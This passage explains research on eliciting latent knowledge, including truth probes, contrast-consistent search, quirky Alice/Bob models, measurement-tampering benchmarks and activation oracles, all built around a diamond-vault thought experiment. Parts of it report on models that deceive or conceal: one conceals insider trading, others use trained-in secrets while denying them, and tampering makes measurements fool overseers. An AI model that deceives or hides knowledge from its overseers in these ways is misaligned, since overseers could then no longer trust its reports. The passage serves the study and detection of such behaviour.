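Some of this ambiguity is easy to reproduce by hand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input *X* to two nodes, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either is 1. This is the traffic rule, but with two reasons to stop that always occur together. The table shows the output of the whole network and of three circuits, first without an intervention and then with one node forced to 0.

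| What remains | No intervention | *A* forced to 0 | *B* forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole network | *X* | *X* | *X* |
| *A* only | *X* | 0 | *X* |
| *B* only | *X* | *X* | 0 |
| *A* and *B* | *X* | *X* | *X* |

Without interventions, all three circuits fit. Preferring the smallest circuit discards the correct one and leaves the other two tied. Intervening on one node at a time leaves only the correct circuit. So interventions can make an explanation unique in a case where simplicity can't, although Méloux and colleagues found many explanations that matched their networks perfectly under interventions.

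Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation of it. If two circuits both carry the information that the diamond is gone, an investigator can read either. The danger is that one circuit tracks the diamond and the other tracks the camera's view, and the investigator has compared them only in scenes where the diamond and the view agree.

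They used toy networks, and later work has looked for the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a single task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested pretrained models from three families and found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. This is mildly encouraging, but a predictor can make confident predictions about a scene that people have misunderstood.

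Part of the variation may come from the methods rather than the networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that circuits for the same model can overlap little when researchers resample the data, and warns that better estimates might remove some of this instability. Circuits that differ in structure may also carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites an experiment in which they did, but reports that its own alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), models can also run several algorithms for the same task in parallel, so in some cases more than one explanation may be correct.

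### Training reporters on interpretability experts

If people can learn to read a network, a reporter might learn to do so from them. Under one proposal, developers would ask the reporter about a specified piece of the predictor and compare its answer with what an interpretability expert concluded after studying that piece with every available tool. The questions would start with small pieces and work up to what the predictor represents about the diamond. A reporter that predicted what people believe after watching the video would do badly, because the experts' answers are about the network rather than the video.

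The second part of the proposal is to interpret the predictor while it is still training. The argument rests on an analogy with names. Astronomers named Neptune in 1846, and the word still refers to that planet because speakers have passed it on ever since. Someone who saw only how the word is used today might have trouble telling what it refers to. Similarly, developers could look for when a concept first appears in the predictor and then follow it. If they knew that training was about to introduce pictures of cats, they would know when to look for a cat detector. The reporter would receive earlier states of each piece of the predictor and its own earlier interpretations of them.

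The continual-learning experiments described earlier give this second part some small-scale support, since keeping concepts close to their earlier values stopped models from losing them. But this worked because someone had checked the concepts at the start, and a predictor may form concepts that no earlier version had. The proposal's defenders accept that a sudden change in the predictor's ontology could break the chain.

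They also accept that the reporter would copy any systematic errors the experts make. This is worrying because, given the counts from small networks, two careful experts could reach incompatible interpretations that both pass the usual tests. A reporter could also become a new kind of simulator that predicts what an expert would conclude about a piece of the network. It would be right wherever the experts are right, but would fail on parts of the predictor that they misread.

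### Contrast-consistent search

Experiments on language models mostly use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. A probe is a very simple reporter. It is usually linear, so it can do little reasoning of its own.

Collin Burns, Haotian Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth in this activity without any labels. Their method, introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, is called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and records the model's activity for both. After removing the average difference between the "yes" and "no" statements, it trains a probe to give them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimize

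(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, CCS was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly, and it stayed accurate when a prompt encouraged a model to answer wrongly. The loss is the same if *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ change places, so CCS can separate true statements from false ones but can't show which group is which. This is the same ambiguity as in the complete swap described earlier, and one trustworthy answer resolves it.

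Other ambiguities are harder to remove. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can give a perfect CCS loss. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million (2²⁰) possible sets of answers, and every set can score as well on this loss as the true one. A linear probe can't express every property, so the result depends on which properties stand out in the model's activity.

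Farquhar and colleagues showed this by adding distractions to the text. When each film review ended with one of two irrelevant words, the probe often learned to detect which word was there instead of whether the review was positive. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn to detect her opinion. In this second case the probe looks like a small human simulator, although the method was meant to find truth.

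The experimenters knew the right answers in both studies. The original CCS tests don't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because people could have answered the questions themselves. Prompting a model to give wrong answers makes its output differ from the truth, but doesn't make human belief differ from it. In the test with Alice, an opinion does differ from the truth, but it was written into the text, whereas people in the vault example form their opinions by looking at misleading evidence.

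### Quirky language models

Alex Mallen and colleagues built a more direct test of ELK in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained a probe on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested it on hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt. The easy questions stand for scenes that people can judge, and the hard ones for scenes they can't.

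The team measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. On the questions where Alice and Bob disagreed, AUROC ranged from 0, if the probe's ranking fully matched Bob's answers, to 1, if it fully matched Alice's.

Probes trained on Alice's answers kept giving her answers in Bob's contexts, even though the model itself gave Bob's. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on. The 75% is a share of that gap, not the share of questions answered correctly. If the model's own answers had an AUROC of 1 with Alice and 0 with Bob, recovering 75% of the gap would give an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

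*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the test on a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and on Mamba, which processes text one step at a time, updating an internal state as it goes. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions scored above 0.70 on Bob's hard ones. Probes trained without labels, including CCS, did worse.

These results are good evidence that a model can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one, and that a simple probe can find the correct one. Mallen's team knew every correct answer, and on Bob's hard questions the truth differs from what a mistaken person would say. In that respect the test is closer to the vault than CCS was. But the comparison is weaker if Bob also makes his mistakes on easy questions, because Alice's labels then rule out his answers during training. In the vault, the human simulator agrees with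 every training answer. A closer test would have Alice and Bob disagree only on the hard questions.

The team also tried anomaly detection, which learns what a model's internal activity looks like in trusted contexts and raises an alarm when the activity differs. It detected Bob's contexts with an AUROC of 0.95. In the vault, such an alarm would behave like "diamond and no tampering", with the same false alarms when the diamond was safe.

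### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the vault example. It introduces four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. In some examples it did happen, and in others it didn't, but tampering made every measurement indicate that it had. The detector has to tell these two cases apart using a model that predicts the measurements well and trusted examples without such tampering.

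This is the four-state vault with text in place of video. In the trusted examples, "it happened" and "the measurements indicate it happened" are the same answer, so training doesn't distinguish them. The two answers differ in the hard cases, where the experimenters know the truth because they constructed the examples. Of the tests described here, this one has the clearest counterparts to the direct translator and the human simulator, since a person who trusted the measurements would be wrong in exactly the faked cases.

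Some techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets, but none reached the best possible performance. Even a technique that reached it might fail on tampering that only an AI could devise, because the benchmark contains only tampering that its designers could invent and label.

### Truth probes and hidden knowledge since 2025

Later experiments have used larger models and more realistic situations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple honest and dishonest responses, then tested them on situations such as a model concealing insider trading. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defense.

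People reading those scenarios could tell that the statements were deceptive, and the experimenters had labels for them. The test therefore shows that probes can detect a lie the experimenters understand. It doesn't show whether a probe would reveal a fact the experimenters had missed, because a probe for "people would call this deceptive" would score just as well.

*Inside-Out* (Zorik Gekhman, Eyal Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models represent but fail to express. It defined a model's knowledge of a question as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. It then compared scores based on what a model is likely to write with scores from a probe on its internal activity. By this measure, three models had on average 40% more knowledge inside than they expressed. For some questions, the probe scored every correct answer above every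 incorrect one, although the model never wrote a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

That is encouraging for ELK, which assumes that the model has knowledge to find. But the questions were factual and the experimenters already knew the answers, so a direct translator and a simulator of well-informed people would give the same answers.

Researchers have also trained models to use knowledge while denying that they have it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by Bartosz Cywiński, Emil Ryd and colleagues, one model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Several methods helped an investigator guess the secret. One of the most effective supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, without looking inside the model. The experimenters had trained each secret into the model, and a person who knew it could have recognized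 it in the replies. The difficulty was concealment, which is a different problem from a model having concepts that people lack or seeing through evidence that fools them.

### Models that describe activations

A probe answers only one question, whereas a reporter for the vault would have to answer many in ordinary language. The closest existing thing to such a reporter is a language model that takes another model's internal activity as input and answers questions about it. Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models in *Activation Oracles*. The oracles could recover facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning, even when those facts did not appear in the text the model was reading. The best oracles matched or beat other methods that use a model's internals on all four tests, and matched or beat every method compared on three. Training on more varied questions improved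 the oracles.

An oracle is much more powerful than a linear probe, so the problem of flexible maps returns. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether earlier systems of this kind reported what was inside the model. They found that a system could do well on common tests without access to the model's internal activity. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information already in the describing model rather than what the other model represented.

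For the vault, this is close to the failure that ELK describes. A reporter that begins as a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people believe, so it may already be a good human simulator before anyone trains it to read the predictor. When the activity is hard to interpret, the easiest way to give the expected answer could be to predict what a person would say. Karvonen's tests guard against this to some extent, because the oracle could not have guessed an invented fact about an invented person. But the experimenters also knew that fact and had not been misled about it.

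Designers can create a gap between what labellers and experimenters know by hiding a camera from the labellers, giving them less time or choosing people with less expertise. Experimenters can then train a reporter on the labellers' answers and test, in cases they understand themselves, whether it follows the labellers or the model. Experiments on measurement tampering already work somewhat like this. The method fails when the experimenters are fooled too, although they might learn a few more answers later. If a stolen diamond turns up at an auction a year later, for example, they can correctly label a video that had convinced everyone. Those labels would cover only the thefts that somebody eventually discovered.
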